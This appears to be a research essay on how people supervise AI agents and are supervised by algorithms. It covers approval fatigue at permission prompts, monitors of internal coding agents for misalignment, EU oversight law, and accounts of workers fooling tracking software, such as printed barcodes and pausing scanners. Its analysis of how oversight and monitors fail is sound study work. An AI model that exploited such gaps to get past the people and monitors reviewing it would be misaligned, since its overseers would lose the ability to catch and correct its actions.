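# How People Behave When They Supervise Algorithms or Are Supervised by Them

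## People under algorithms and people over them

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions with tools, such as running commands or sending messages. As a safeguard, many agents pause before certain actions so that a person can approve or reject them. For example, a software developer might give a coding agent an afternoon's task. The agent reads files, edits some of them and runs tests, and it repeatedly shows the developer a permission prompt, which is a request to approve one action before it runs. The fiftieth prompt is for a shell command, a typed instruction to the operating system. The previous forty-nine requests were harmless, the developer is busy with another problem, and approving takes one keystroke.

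Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate proves little by itself, since most commands are safe. The same announcement describes a more telling experiment, in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and swapped one prompt in each session for a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% once they had seen 50 or more prompts. They were working in a test environment, so they had less to lose than the developer above, and Anthropic was arguing for an automated check that it wanted users to adopt. Still, the drop fits what engineers report. "I don't want to sit there and click approve all the time," one of them says in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*. This decline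 in attention after many repeated approval requests is usually called approval fatigue, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* treats it as the drawback of asking before every command or file change. Since August 2026, new sessions on several of the company's plans have started with the automated check in place of most prompts, though Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

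The developer in this scene is a reviewer, someone whose job is to check an algorithm's output or an agent's actions and stop what is wrong. Other writers call this person an overseer, an approver or a human in the loop. Many plans for keeping agents safe depend on reviewers, and some laws, including the EU's AI Act, require human oversight of high-risk systems. The job is new. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 industry survey in which 31% of developers used AI agents and a smaller follow-up in April 2026 in which 59% did. Research on people whose work is directed by an algorithm goes back further.

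### How algorithms manage people

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, track, rate, reward or discipline workers, tasks a human manager once did. The review essay *Algorithmic Management* traces the concept to a 2015 study of the ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft. The practice has since spread to ordinary employment. *Algorithmic management in a work context* (Jarrahi, Newlands and colleagues, 2021) describes shops that schedule staff by predicted demand and call centres that use voice analysis to decide whether workers sound empathetic enough.

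In *Algorithms at Work*, Kellogg, Valentine and Christin (2020) sorted this research using a scheme Richard Edwards proposed in 1979. Edwards argued that employers direct work, evaluate it, and discipline workers through punishment and reward. Kellogg and her co-authors found that algorithms do each of these in two ways.

Employers use algorithms to direct workers by restricting and recommending. Uber's app restricted what drivers knew by hiding a passenger's destination until the driver had accepted the ride, which made it hard to judge whether the trip would pay. Recommending can do good. At Crisis Text Line, a service that connects people in crisis with volunteer counsellors, an algorithm identified the word "ibuprofen" as 16 times more likely than "suicide" to predict a need for emergency aid. Moving messages with such words up the queue helped cut the response time for high-risk texters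 from 120 seconds to 39.

Companies use algorithms to evaluate workers by recording and rating what they do. In one large warehouse operation, a handheld scanner logged when a worker was late or searched the wrong bin, a program turned the log into a score, and a score that stayed low triggered an alert to a manager. Ratings often come from customers, who are not accountable for the ratings they give. Companies also use algorithms to discipline workers by replacing or rewarding them. Ride-hailing platforms deactivate drivers whose average rating falls too low, while platform workers who accept what the algorithm assigns get more work and higher pay.

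Assembly lines and rulebooks also controlled work, but Kellogg and colleagues argue that algorithms control more of what a worker does, respond immediately, are more opaque, and often remove the manager a worker could have appealed to. Such control extends beyond drivers and warehouse staff. A tool for reviewing an agent's work also restricts what the reviewer sees, recommends an answer whenever it marks an action as low-risk, and may record how many items the reviewer clears in an hour.

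### Under, over, and both at once

A warehouse picker, who fetches items from shelves at a pace enforced by a scanner, works under an algorithm. A judge who weighs a computed risk score and a developer who uses a coding agent work over one, in the sense that they are free to depart from its output. Some people are in both positions at once.

Jarrahi and colleagues recount research on police departments that brought in data tools to monitor crime and ended up using them to monitor officers as well. The officers disliked the extra managerial control and felt that their experience counted for less. Kellogg and colleagues describe a case in which Uber's identity check could not confirm that a driver who had shaved off his beard was the man in the photo on file, so online micro-workers compared the two pictures and decided. These workers review an algorithm's failures for a living, but platforms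 for such small tasks ban workers who do not comply or make their profiles hard to find.

Software engineers may be moving the same way. TechSpot's *Amazon engineers say AI has turned coding into an assembly line*, which summarises a New York Times report of May 2025, describes teams half their former size that must still deliver the same volume of code and spend more of the day checking what AI has written. The programmer Simon Willison told the newspaper that code review is "most of the job" with these tools, and he repeated the remark on his blog (Willison, 2025). The Amazon case is close but not exact, because the pressure comes from managers' deadlines as much as from any tracking software. A reviewer of AI agents whose employer tracks the speed of each decision is clearly both supervising algorithms and supervised by one. The reviewer's task is to stop bad actions, but the speed measure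 favours quick approval. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) list productivity targets that reward fast acceptance among the things that can undermine oversight.

### The review chain

For a reviewer to stop a harmful action, four things have to go right. The system has to put the action in front of the reviewer. The reviewer has to examine it, recognise that it is wrong, and then stop it. As probabilities, for a harmful item:

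P(stopped) = P(shown) × P(examined, if shown) × P(recognised, if examined) × P(stopped, if recognised)

The left-hand side is the catch rate, the share of harmful or wrong items that a reviewer stops. Because the factors multiply, the catch rate can't be higher than the lowest one. For example, even a reviewer who understands every command perfectly can't stop one that a settings file has already let through.

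| Factor | What has to happen | Behaviour that weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| P(shown) | The action reaches the reviewer before it runs | Switching prompts off; granting blanket permissions; other workarounds (informal practices that get the work done by avoiding a prescribed step) |
| P(examined, if shown) | The reviewer reads it with some attention | Approval fatigue; reading the finished code but not the commands; clearing items unread to meet a quota |
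| P(recognised, if examined) | The reviewer sees that it is wrong | Automation bias (accepting a machine's output over contrary evidence, or missing what the machine failed to flag); accepting work one cannot judge |
| P(stopped, if recognised) | The reviewer rejects or halts it | Letting it pass to avoid delay, conflict or blame |

The chain is a way to sort evidence, not an established model. Its arithmetic is the chain rule of probability, and it holds as long as nobody stops an item without going through the earlier steps. People sometimes do, as when a developer rejects a dangerous command only because it looks slow. The boundaries between steps are also unclear, since it is hard to say whether a half-second glance counts as examining. A change that raises one factor can also lower another. With more prompts, the reviewer is shown more actions but probably examines a smaller share of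 them. To measure the factors, an organisation would have to run seeded tests, which place known errors in the review queue.

The published framework closest to this chain is by Gaube and colleagues, and it came out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers. They say that to monitor an AI system, an overseer must have the relevant information available, detect it, and interpret it correctly. To intervene, the overseer must also be able to act, and some available action must be feasible at that moment. They also treat monitoring as a signal detection task, which adds a measure the chain leaves out, the number of harmless actions a reviewer blocks. This number matters because a reviewer who rejects every request catches every harmful action but is useless.

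*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) starts from the person instead of the item. Its four conditions, as *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) restates them, are causal power (the means to intervene), epistemic access (enough knowledge to recognise a risk), self-control (being neither exhausted nor drunk, for example) and fitting intentions (wanting to do the job properly). Causal power belongs to the last factor in the chain and epistemic access mostly to recognition. Fitting intentions belong to more than one factor, because a reviewer who does not care will examine less and also let through more of the problems they notice.

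### What fieldwork can establish

Much of what is known about people under algorithms comes from ethnography, in which a researcher spends time with people in their ordinary setting, watching what they do and asking them about it as it happens. The main argument for this method is that what people say can differ from what they do. In *Talk Is Cheap*, Jerolmack and Khan (2014) call the mistake of inferring behavior from people's statements the "attitudinal fallacy". In one hiring study they cite, employers' survey answers about a hypothetical applicant implied that a Black man with a criminal record would have a 61.7% chance of a callback. When such men actually applied, the rate was 14.7%. The employers were not necessarily lying. In another example, factory workers who overstated how often they went to union meetings seemed to be answering how often they should go.

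Asking developers how carefully they check what their agent does invites the same substitution. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers, and they note that the survey's frequencies are perceptions, not observed behaviour. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) is based on interviews in which developers described what they do before, during and after an agent's run. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) came closer to fieldwork by watching 19 experienced developers, over shared screens, supervise agents on tasks from their own projects. They then had each developer draw the workflow as a diagram, and the observations filled in steps that the diagrams had left out. But the developers were thinking aloud in front of researchers for about 40 minutes, so the sessions are poor evidence of how someone responds to the fiftieth prompt of a dull afternoon.

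Observing people over a long period can show what they do, why they do it and under what conditions. It can also reveal conduct that nobody thought to ask about, such as food couriers faking their GPS position to work outside their assigned zone. It cannot show how common the conduct is. Small (2009), in *How many cases do I need?*, considers a student who wants her 35 interviews to be generalisable, so she draws 100 names at random from a telephone directory; 60 of the people she calls hang up. Small argues that borrowing the language of random sampling does not make a handful of cases representative. He also reports the complaint that researchers choose cases where the behaviour occurs and so learn little about people who do not engage in it. A later review, *Which Cases Do I Need?*, separates conceptual from empirical generalisability. A warehouse study may supply the idea that quotas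 make people skip checks, but finding out what share of agent reviewers skip them takes logs, surveys and experiments.

The literature on algorithmic management has its own weaknesses. Outside platform work it is still largely about warehouses, and *Algorithmic Management* faults it for generalising from single cases. (A representative survey in Spain and Germany found that the most common use of such software was scheduling, which is much milder than the practices in a typical case study.) Many of the field accounts also rest on what workers told researchers. Dasgupta, Carbery and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic management and worker agency*, tried to redress this with 37 interviews with 17 managers of delivery platforms, though these are self-reports too. According to the managers, platforms notice workers' tricks and close the gaps, so the literature may describe tricks that no longer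 work.

The last weakness matters most for oversight. Many scholars in this field start from labour process theory, which holds that employers seek control and workers inevitably resist it, and Kellogg and colleagues say openly that the theory leads them to highlight harm to workers. Researchers who look for resistance will find the courier with the fake GPS sooner than the one who grumbles and complies. They are also likely to overlook the reviewer who approves everything an agent proposes, although reviewers often fail through this kind of quiet compliance.

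### From the warehouse picker to the agent reviewer

Reviewers of agents also differ from pickers in whose interests the software serves, which affects which findings carry over. The scanner enforces the employer's pace, and a picker who beats it gains some rest or protection from dismissal. A coding agent serves the person who reviews it. Of the developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed, 80% used agents to finish tasks faster and 83% said that agents reduced their workload. When such a developer approves a command with little scrutiny, it is usually to get the task done rather than to outwit a boss.

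Developers who benefit from an agent's output have a reason to approve its actions quickly and a reason to check them carefully. Each quick approval brings the finished work a little closer. Anthropic reports that among its business customers, people who use the automated check ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes), although more productive developers may simply be more likely to adopt it. Agents rarely delete a database, but when one does, the developer loses their own database. Someone hired to check other people's agents neither gains from the finished work nor bears the loss of a database.

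The two groups are also paid for different things. Pickers have to keep up a rate to keep their wages, since warehouse software can get slow workers dismissed, and most tasks on the micro-work platform Amazon Mechanical Turk paid only one or two dollars an hour on average. Developers typically earn a salary for producing software that works, and reading prompts adds nothing to it. Dasgupta and colleagues note that some couriers resent the algorithm but do nothing because they depend on the income and fear sanctions. Pickers can escape the scanner only by quitting, but developers can often turn the prompts off and keep their jobs, which lowers P(shown).

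Findings about attention should therefore carry over best, because reviewing a long run of harmless items is just as tedious for people who are well paid. Findings about resistance to an employer should carry over worst to developers who review their own agents. They may fit quite well where reviewing is itself a tracked and poorly paid job, because a contractor who reviews the actions of other people's agents to meet an hourly quota has more in common with the picker than with the developer.

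## Where laws and companies rely on a diligent reviewer

Three European Union laws set out what a reviewer must do or be able to do. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs when a person must take part in a decision. The AI Act lists the abilities that person needs, and the Platform Work Directive adds requirements for staffing and for protecting reviewers from dismissal. AI companies also rely on reviewers, mostly through the design of their products, and usually give the job to whoever is using the AI agent.

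### GDPR Article 22 and the token human

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly serious way, as the automatic refusal of a loan does. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

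Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company can argue that it does not apply if a clerk confirms each automated refusal. Europe's data protection authorities tried to prevent this in 2018 with guidelines stating that a token gesture does not count as human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If a clerk routinely applies the computer's result without influencing it, the decision still counts as solely automated.

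Courts have since looked at what such reviewers do in practice. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on Uber drivers who had lost their accounts over suspected fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their role was little more than symbolic. That December the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. This applies even if one of the lender's employees signs the refusal. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, report that Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for firing drivers through automated systems.

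Whether human involvement is meaningful depends partly on how the reviewer behaves, which is hard to judge from the outside. A regulator could check how often a clerk departs from the algorithm's result. But a clerk who almost never does so may be inattentive, or the algorithm may be good.

### The AI Act: an able reviewer

The AI Act's oversight rules cover high-risk systems, which include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. An ordinary coding agent would usually fall outside this category. However, IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, explains to companies that classification depends on a system's purpose and actual use, so an agent that ranks job applicants could count as high-risk.

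The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while the systems are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable the reviewer to:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and to detect anomalies and unexpected performance;
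- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

In the review chain, the first three abilities help with examining and recognising a problem, and the last two with stopping it. Because all five are abilities, a provider complies by making good review possible. Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate and does not require anyone to show that reviewers catch errors at all. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes the resulting difficulty: there is no clear standard for when oversight is effective or when overseers understand a system's limitations well enough, and testing either would be complex.

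The remedy for automation bias is especially weak because a reviewer can know about the bias and still approve the fiftieth item without reading it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address two causes of the bias, the design of the system and the context in which people use it. The deployer controls much of that context. For example, the provider can put a warning on the screen, but the deployer decides how many cases a reviewer gets each day.

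According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. They must also monitor the system's operation, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Deployers are otherwise free to organise their own resources to carry out the oversight measures the provider has specified. Article 26 sets no limit on caseload and no minimum time per decision. IAPP reports that in practice teams point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough to document their oversight, though a chart that shows who has authority doesn't show what that person does with a doubtful case.

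The Act specifies how many reviewers are required in only one situation. Two competent people must separately verify a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as facial recognition, before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, postponed them. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For the stand-alone uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit, the original date was 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for those uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. There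 is also a large exception for older systems. According to the law firm summary *EU AI Act Update* (Orrick, 2026), the duties apply to an Annex III system already on the market before December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A bank could therefore keep using an old credit model for years without an Article 26 reviewer, though GDPR Article 22 would still apply to the model.

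### The Platform Work Directive: a staffed and protected reviewer

The Platform Work Directive covers companies that organise work through an app or website and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. It therefore protects the drivers and couriers studied in research on algorithmic management. The platform's own staff review the software's decisions about these workers.

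The directive is more practical than the AI Act about reviewers' working conditions. *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (EUR-Lex, 2024) requires platforms to have enough staff for effective oversight. Reviewers must have the competence, training and authority they need, including the power to override automated decisions, and must be protected from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing their job. At least every two years, the platform must also evaluate how individual automated decisions affect workers, with workers' representatives involved. If it finds that such decisions have infringed someone's rights, it must take steps to prevent a repeat, which may mean changing the system or discontinuing it.

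A human being must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, which is a stricter rule than the one for less serious decisions. The platform must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect and provide a contact person with whom the worker can discuss it. The worker can then request a review, and the platform has two weeks to send a substantiated written reply. These rules also cover self-employed workers, with an exception for some business users. The directive does not define what it means for a human being to "take" a decision, so a manager who clicks through thirty recommended suspensions in a morning has arguably taken thirty decisions, even if that involvement was only token.

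Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only four met the deadline, Stawiska (2026) reported the next day in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*. Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*, names them as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. Simet and Bacciarelli, who published on 1 December, counted three and left out Lithuania. Haász adds that about ten other states had finished consultations or published plans, while Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had already put parts of the directive into law. Simet and Bacciarelli report that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. Germany's upper house passed a resolution in September asking the federal government for a bill (Eurofound, 2026).

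About 43 million people in the EU work through platforms, and most of them do not yet have these rights in national law. Some EU lawmakers want to go further. ITPro's *EU lawmakers want to limit the use of 'algorithmic management' systems* describes proposals for human oversight of all decisions that such systems take or support. An estimated 42% of EU workers are subject to these systems, so the proposals would require a great deal of human review.

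### What AI companies ask of users and staff

No comparable statute describes the person who answers an agent's permission prompts, who in most products is the user. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that developers, deployers and users should share oversight, but that it currently falls almost entirely on users. Companies encourage users to check outputs and prevent harm, but in the paper's view users have virtually no effective means of doing so. Users also have to review while trying to get the task done, whereas a platform's reviewer under the directive is at least assigned to review.

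Permission prompts work through the harness, the software that turns a model's output into actions. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) explain that a harness can include approval checkpoints, which limit how much the agent does on its own. The number of actions the user sees depends on where those checkpoints are. Anthropic's switch to an automated check means fewer prompts for the user. But its advice to review high-stakes production changes personally still relies on users to recognize which changes are high-stakes and slow down for them.

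Code review comes later, when a developer, often a colleague of the one who ran the agent, reads the proposed change before it is merged into the shared code. The reviewer can look at the finished change and usually has some time to do so. But the agent has already run its commands by then, so code review can keep a faulty function out of the product but can't restore a database that the agent deleted while working. Mitchell and colleagues argue more broadly that reviewing outputs alone does not reliably catch agents' errors. The reviewer also has to understand code that they didn't write, and that perhaps no one else on the team wrote either.

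Staff at AI laboratories use agents so much that people cannot read everything the agents do. *How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment* (2026) describes OpenAI's approach, in which a language model reads the records of the company's internal coding agents and flags suspicious ones for people to review. The reviewers are employees who did not set the agent's task, so they are less tempted to approve its actions without scrutiny. But they depend heavily on the monitor. Suppose, for illustration, that a monitor flags 60% of harmful sessions and reviewers correctly judge 90% of the sessions they see. Together they identify 54% of harmful sessions, and more careful reviewing could raise that to at most 60%. If the monitor reads a session after it has ended, a correct judgement leads to an investigation or a repair but comes too late to prevent the harmful action.

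### Green's objection

Ben Green made the best-known case against relying on human reviewers in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green surveyed 41 policies and found three approaches. Some policies restrict solely automated decisions, as GDPR Article 22 does, some emphasize that officials can override the algorithm, and some require officials' input to be meaningful.

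Green argues from the empirical premise that people are mostly unable to do what these policies require. They defer to bad recommendations, and when they override, they often override good ones. Green concludes, first, that oversight rules legitimise flawed systems. An agency that wants to use an algorithm too inaccurate or too controversial to run by itself can give an official the power to override it and present the result as safe, without anyone asking whether the agency should use the algorithm at all. Second, the rules put responsibility on the wrong people. When the system harms someone, the official who approved the decision takes the blame, although agency leaders chose the system and a vendor built it. Green would instead have agencies show, before they adopt an algorithm, that it is suitable and that the planned oversight works.

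Green was writing about governments, but the argument applies to AI agents with little change. If users stop only one dangerous command in twenty, as Anthropic's testers did late in their sessions, then a permission prompt prevents little harm and still leaves a record that the user said yes. But the argument depends on reviewers being unreliable. If they reliably caught most errors, an agency would be right to think that adding a reviewer made a system safer, and the charge of false legitimacy would be much weaker. The point about responsibility would still partly hold, since even a good reviewer has no say over which system the employer buys.

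Defenders of human review can reply that a named reviewer gives affected people someone to appeal to, regardless of how many errors reviewers catch. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, in which nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. The survey does not establish who cleared them or how, but it suggests that many deactivations are mistakes that someone can correct. Reviewing an appeal is also easier than routine checking, because the worker identifies the doubtful case and can explain what the software got wrong.

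A reviewer also gives the institution someone who can stop the system. Without one, a bank that discovers a fault in its credit model may have nobody with the standing duty and the power to suspend it the same day. Even a person who reviews routine cases badly might still halt a system once many people complain.

Both replies are sound, but they justify only a right of appeal and a power to suspend. The rules also rely on the reviewer to catch errors before they cause harm, which is the role of the person at a permission prompt, and neither reply supports that. The appeal argument is particularly weak for permission prompts. A courier who loses an account will complain, but when a command copies private files to the wrong server, the people harmed may not know about it.

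### Four assumptions that evidence can test

The laws and company practices share four assumptions about the reviewer, and each implies something that researchers or employers could observe.

| Assumption | Where it appears | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Time: the reviewer can examine each item | "Sufficient human resources" in the Platform Work Directive; any prompt that a user must answer before work continues | Reviewers have more items than they can read, or approve them faster than anyone could read them |
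| Attention: the reviewer keeps looking after many harmless items | Awareness of automation bias in AI Act Article 14; permission prompts | The catch rate falls as a session goes on |
| Competence: the reviewer can tell a wrong item from a right one | The GDPR guidelines; AI Act Article 26; code review | Reviewers miss seeded errors even when they have time and are trying |
| Authority: the reviewer can stop what is wrong and will do so | All three laws; the reject button on a prompt | Reviewers notice errors and let them pass, or suffer for the delays they cause |

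Reid and colleagues give reasons to doubt two of these in the case of agents. One failure they list, oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene, is a problem of time. They also note that checking an agent's output in law, unlike in software, takes a qualified practitioner, which makes competence expensive. Mitchell and colleagues observe that governance frameworks specify what overseers must be able to do but contain little about whether people can realistically do it at each decision.

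The rules also secure some of the four conditions better than others. An employer can train reviewers, write their authority into a job description and document both before the first case arrives. The Platform Work Directive also protects reviewers from dismissal. Staffing is harder to verify, because what counts as sufficient depends on how long a proper check takes. Attention has the least support. The AI Act's only specific provision for it is that reviewers should be able to remain aware that their attention may lapse.

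## Gaming the measures by which work is judged

An employer will want evidence that its reviewers are working. The easiest things to count are how many items they clear in an hour and how often an auditor agrees with them, but a reviewer can score well on both without catching anything harmful. Two sociologists who took factory jobs thirty years apart recorded how their coworkers on piece rates dealt with a similar gap between what the company counted and what it wanted.

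### Quotas and "making out"

Donald Roy spent 11 months in the mid-1940s as a machinist in a steel processing mill for his doctoral research. *Back to the Shop Floor* (Pendleton, Lupton and colleagues, 2019) reviews his observations. The operators earned more for each extra piece, but they limited their output, contrary to what simple economics predicts. On well-paid jobs they stopped at an informal ceiling, which Roy called quota restriction, because they expected management to re-time the job and cut the rate if they earned too much. On badly paid jobs they worked slowly to push managers into re-timing the work in their favour. Some operators stockpiled finished pieces and logged them later at a better rate, and operators soon complained to anyone who earned too much.

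Roy thought most of this was sensible, given what the operators knew. But they sometimes worked fast for no visible economic gain, and they talked about their earnings so constantly that Roy wondered whether they were really comparing game scores.

Michael Burawoy took a job in the same machine shop in the 1970s and built a theory on the game its operators called "making out", which meant beating the quota by enough to earn a bonus. It is the classic example of a work game, an informal contest among workers to beat a quota or tracking system. Jobs with generous rates were "gravy" and jobs with harsh ones were "stinkers", so the result was uncertain enough to hold an operator's interest. Winning brought pride and standing on the shop floor and made a dull shift pass faster.

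Playing the game also led operators to consent to the quota, while the company got the extra output. Operators had to accept the quota as the thing to beat, and someone absorbed in beating it spends little time asking whether it is fair. Burawoy got caught up in the game himself, even though he knew the theory. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) quotes his admission that he was "struck by my own absorption" in a game that he knew furthered his exploitation.

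Roy emphasised the output that the company lost and Burawoy the effort that it gained, and both can be true of the same shop. Roy's finding suggests that reviewers who can clear 80 items an hour may agree to stop at 60 if they expect their employer to make 80 the new target. That would leave more time for each item, but reviewers might not spend it reading, since Roy's colleagues spent much of the time they saved away from their machines.

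Scholars disagree about how far the argument about consent extends beyond that machine shop, and Burawoy himself applied it narrowly. In an interview with Paula Varela (2019), *Manufacturing Consent: A Concern That Lasted 40 Years*, he said that such games belonged to a sector with strong trade unions and that this way of organising consent had more or less disappeared in the 1980s. He left open whether today's quieter workers consent or merely comply. *Thinking with and beyond Michael Burawoy* (2026) argues that workplace AI does not produce this kind of consent at all, because it brings closer surveillance, opaque decisions and more intense work.

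### Tricks in Amazon's warehouses

Cheon and Erickson's study is the most detailed account of work games under tracking software. For two years from September 2020, Cheon followed three online communities that Amazon warehouse workers run for themselves, two on Reddit and one on Discord. She read posts for two or three hours a week in the first year, then spent at least twenty hours a week online during two intensive periods. She also collected the most-discussed posts. She recruited 16 workers from these communities for interviews that averaged 81 minutes. They came from 16 warehouses in 12 US states, all had started at the lowest grade, and none was a manager.

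Cheon never observed work inside a warehouse, so the evidence for these tricks is what workers say they or their colleagues do. The researchers argue that a partnership with Amazon would have restricted what they could report. Even without one, many workers refused to talk, some because they suspected that Cheon worked for the company. People who join forums to discuss their productivity rates probably also know more tricks than most workers.

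The main measure is the rate, the number of items a worker handles per hour. According to the online discussions, a newly hired picker needs a rate of a little over 200, and a picker in peak season needs 420, or one item every eight or nine seconds. The system calculates the rate from barcode scans. It also records "time off task" when too many minutes pass between scans, and one interviewee said more than two hours of it meant instant dismissal. Managers can edit these records, but the worker first has to explain the gap.

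Since the system registers scans, most tricks change when or where a scan happens. The software gives pickers a route through the shelves, and a route with widely spaced items lowers a picker's rate however fast they walk. A picker with a bad route logs out of the scanner and waits about five minutes. Because nobody is working on those orders, the software reassigns them to a colleague, who then has to walk the bad route. The first picker logs back in and gets a new route, which is probably better, and loses less by waiting than by walking the original one.

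"Virtual picking" works because a scanner reads a barcode without checking where it is. Pickers are supposed to scan a container, then the shelf label, then the item. One worker, who had a laptop and a printer on her cart, printed the shelf and item barcodes and scanned them all while standing in one place. The software recorded her as a very fast picker. She complained that the prescribed sequence sent pickers back and forth on the same trips, which suggests that she was trying to avoid extra walking rather than leaving items behind.

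A stower, who loads items onto shelves, described a trick for shelving ten copies of the same book. He is supposed to scan a book, put it on the shelf, scan the shelf, and repeat this for each copy. Instead he holds one copy, scans it and the shelf ten times in a row, and then shelves all ten books in one pile. This sharply reduces his average time per item. If he miscounts, though, the database no longer matches the shelf, and he named such mismatches as Amazon's biggest problem.

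Other tricks hide time away from work. The time since the last scan does not count while the menu is open on a picker's screen, so pickers open it before going to the bathroom. Breaks are measured from the last scan before them to the first scan after, so a worker can prepare two items, scan one as the break begins and leave the other ready to scan on returning. Two stowers at neighbouring stations can cover for each other. When one leaves, the other walks over after two or three minutes and stows a single item under the absent worker's login.

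Cheon and Erickson sort the tricks into three forms. In active consenting-resistance, workers accept the aim of a high rate and deceive the software to reach it, as in virtual picking. In passive consenting-resistance, they keep up the rate but break a rule without being noticed, for example by sitting on a box at a station that has no chair. In non-consenting resistance, they no longer try to keep up the rate, and may clock in from elsewhere with a fake GPS location or hide in the restroom.

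Most of the tricks take the first form, and Cheon and Erickson expect Amazon to tolerate them because they serve its interest in high productivity. The categories can be hard to separate, though. Opening the menu to go to the bathroom counts as playing the game and hiding in the bathroom counts as refusing it, but the two may differ by only a few minutes. Cheon and Erickson also treat the games as voluntary because nobody has to use a trick, but "consent" may be too strong a word when a worker would otherwise miss the rate and risk dismissal.

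### Two games behind the wheel

Lindsey Cameron (2022), in *"Making Out" While Driving*, found that ride-hailing drivers play games at work, though most have no colleagues to play with. Cameron interviewed 63 drivers in 23 North American cities, many two or three times over four years, and also worked as a driver.

Some drivers played what Cameron calls the relational game, in which they won by pleasing customers and their ratings in the app served as the score. They carried chargers and water, decorated their cars and counselled passengers after break-ups. The company required only a rating in the mid-fours, yet one driver spent two months trying to get from 4.8 to 4.9 for fun. These drivers mostly trusted the app and went where it sent them.

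Drivers playing the efficiency game tried to earn the most money in the least time. They avoided conversation, refused to stop for fast food and turned down rides that looked short, such as those starting at a grocery store. They distrusted the app's figures and kept their own spreadsheets. After the app miscalculated a fare, Cameron spent twenty minutes searching for a support number, then selected "I have a safety issue" to get a call back, whether or not there was one. The safety category exists to put urgent cases first, but it was also the quickest way to reach a person.

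Both games kept people driving. In a later study, Cameron (2024) found that drivers who follow the algorithm's suggestions and drivers who manipulate it both work actively toward what the company wants. Knowledge at Wharton's *Is Algorithmic Management Too Controlling* gives the example of drivers who decline several rides in a row to push up prices. These drivers feel they are making choices, and the company keeps them online, which is one of its main aims. This is evidence against the claim that algorithmic management can't produce consent. The consent may be short-lived, however, since Cameron cites estimates that 40 to 70 percent of drivers leave each year.

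Companies can also create games. Vasudevan and Chan (2022), in *Gamification and work games*, studied the badges, missions and progress displays that Uber built into its redesigned app. They distinguish between "grinding", in which drivers go along with these features and work as much as they can, and "oppositional play", in which drivers use the same features in ways Uber did not intend. An employer that adds a leaderboard to a review queue will probably see both kinds of behavior.

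### Why measures get gamed

Factory workers, warehouse workers and drivers game a measure when they can raise it without doing more of the work it is meant to track. A scan is supposed to show that a warehouse worker went to the shelf, but a worker with a printed barcode can scan it without going. The shortcut also has to save enough effort to justify the risk of getting caught. When honest work is the easiest way to get a good score, pursuing the score does no harm. Drivers in the relational game chased their ratings obsessively, but they got five stars by treating passengers well.

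Colleagues matter because they spread tricks, turning one person's shortcut into common practice. Roy's workmates taught newcomers the ceiling in person. Amazon's workers rarely have time to talk on the job, so they learn mostly from online forums, and Cheon and Erickson conclude that keeping a system opaque does not stop workers from trying to find out how it works. Workers can also start a game without this sharing, as most of Cameron's drivers did when they worked out their own rules alone.

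All of these conditions can hold for people who review AI agents for pay. A click on "approve" stands in for a judgement and takes almost no effort, and contractors who do the same job can find each other online. Developers who review their own agents usually have no such score to raise.

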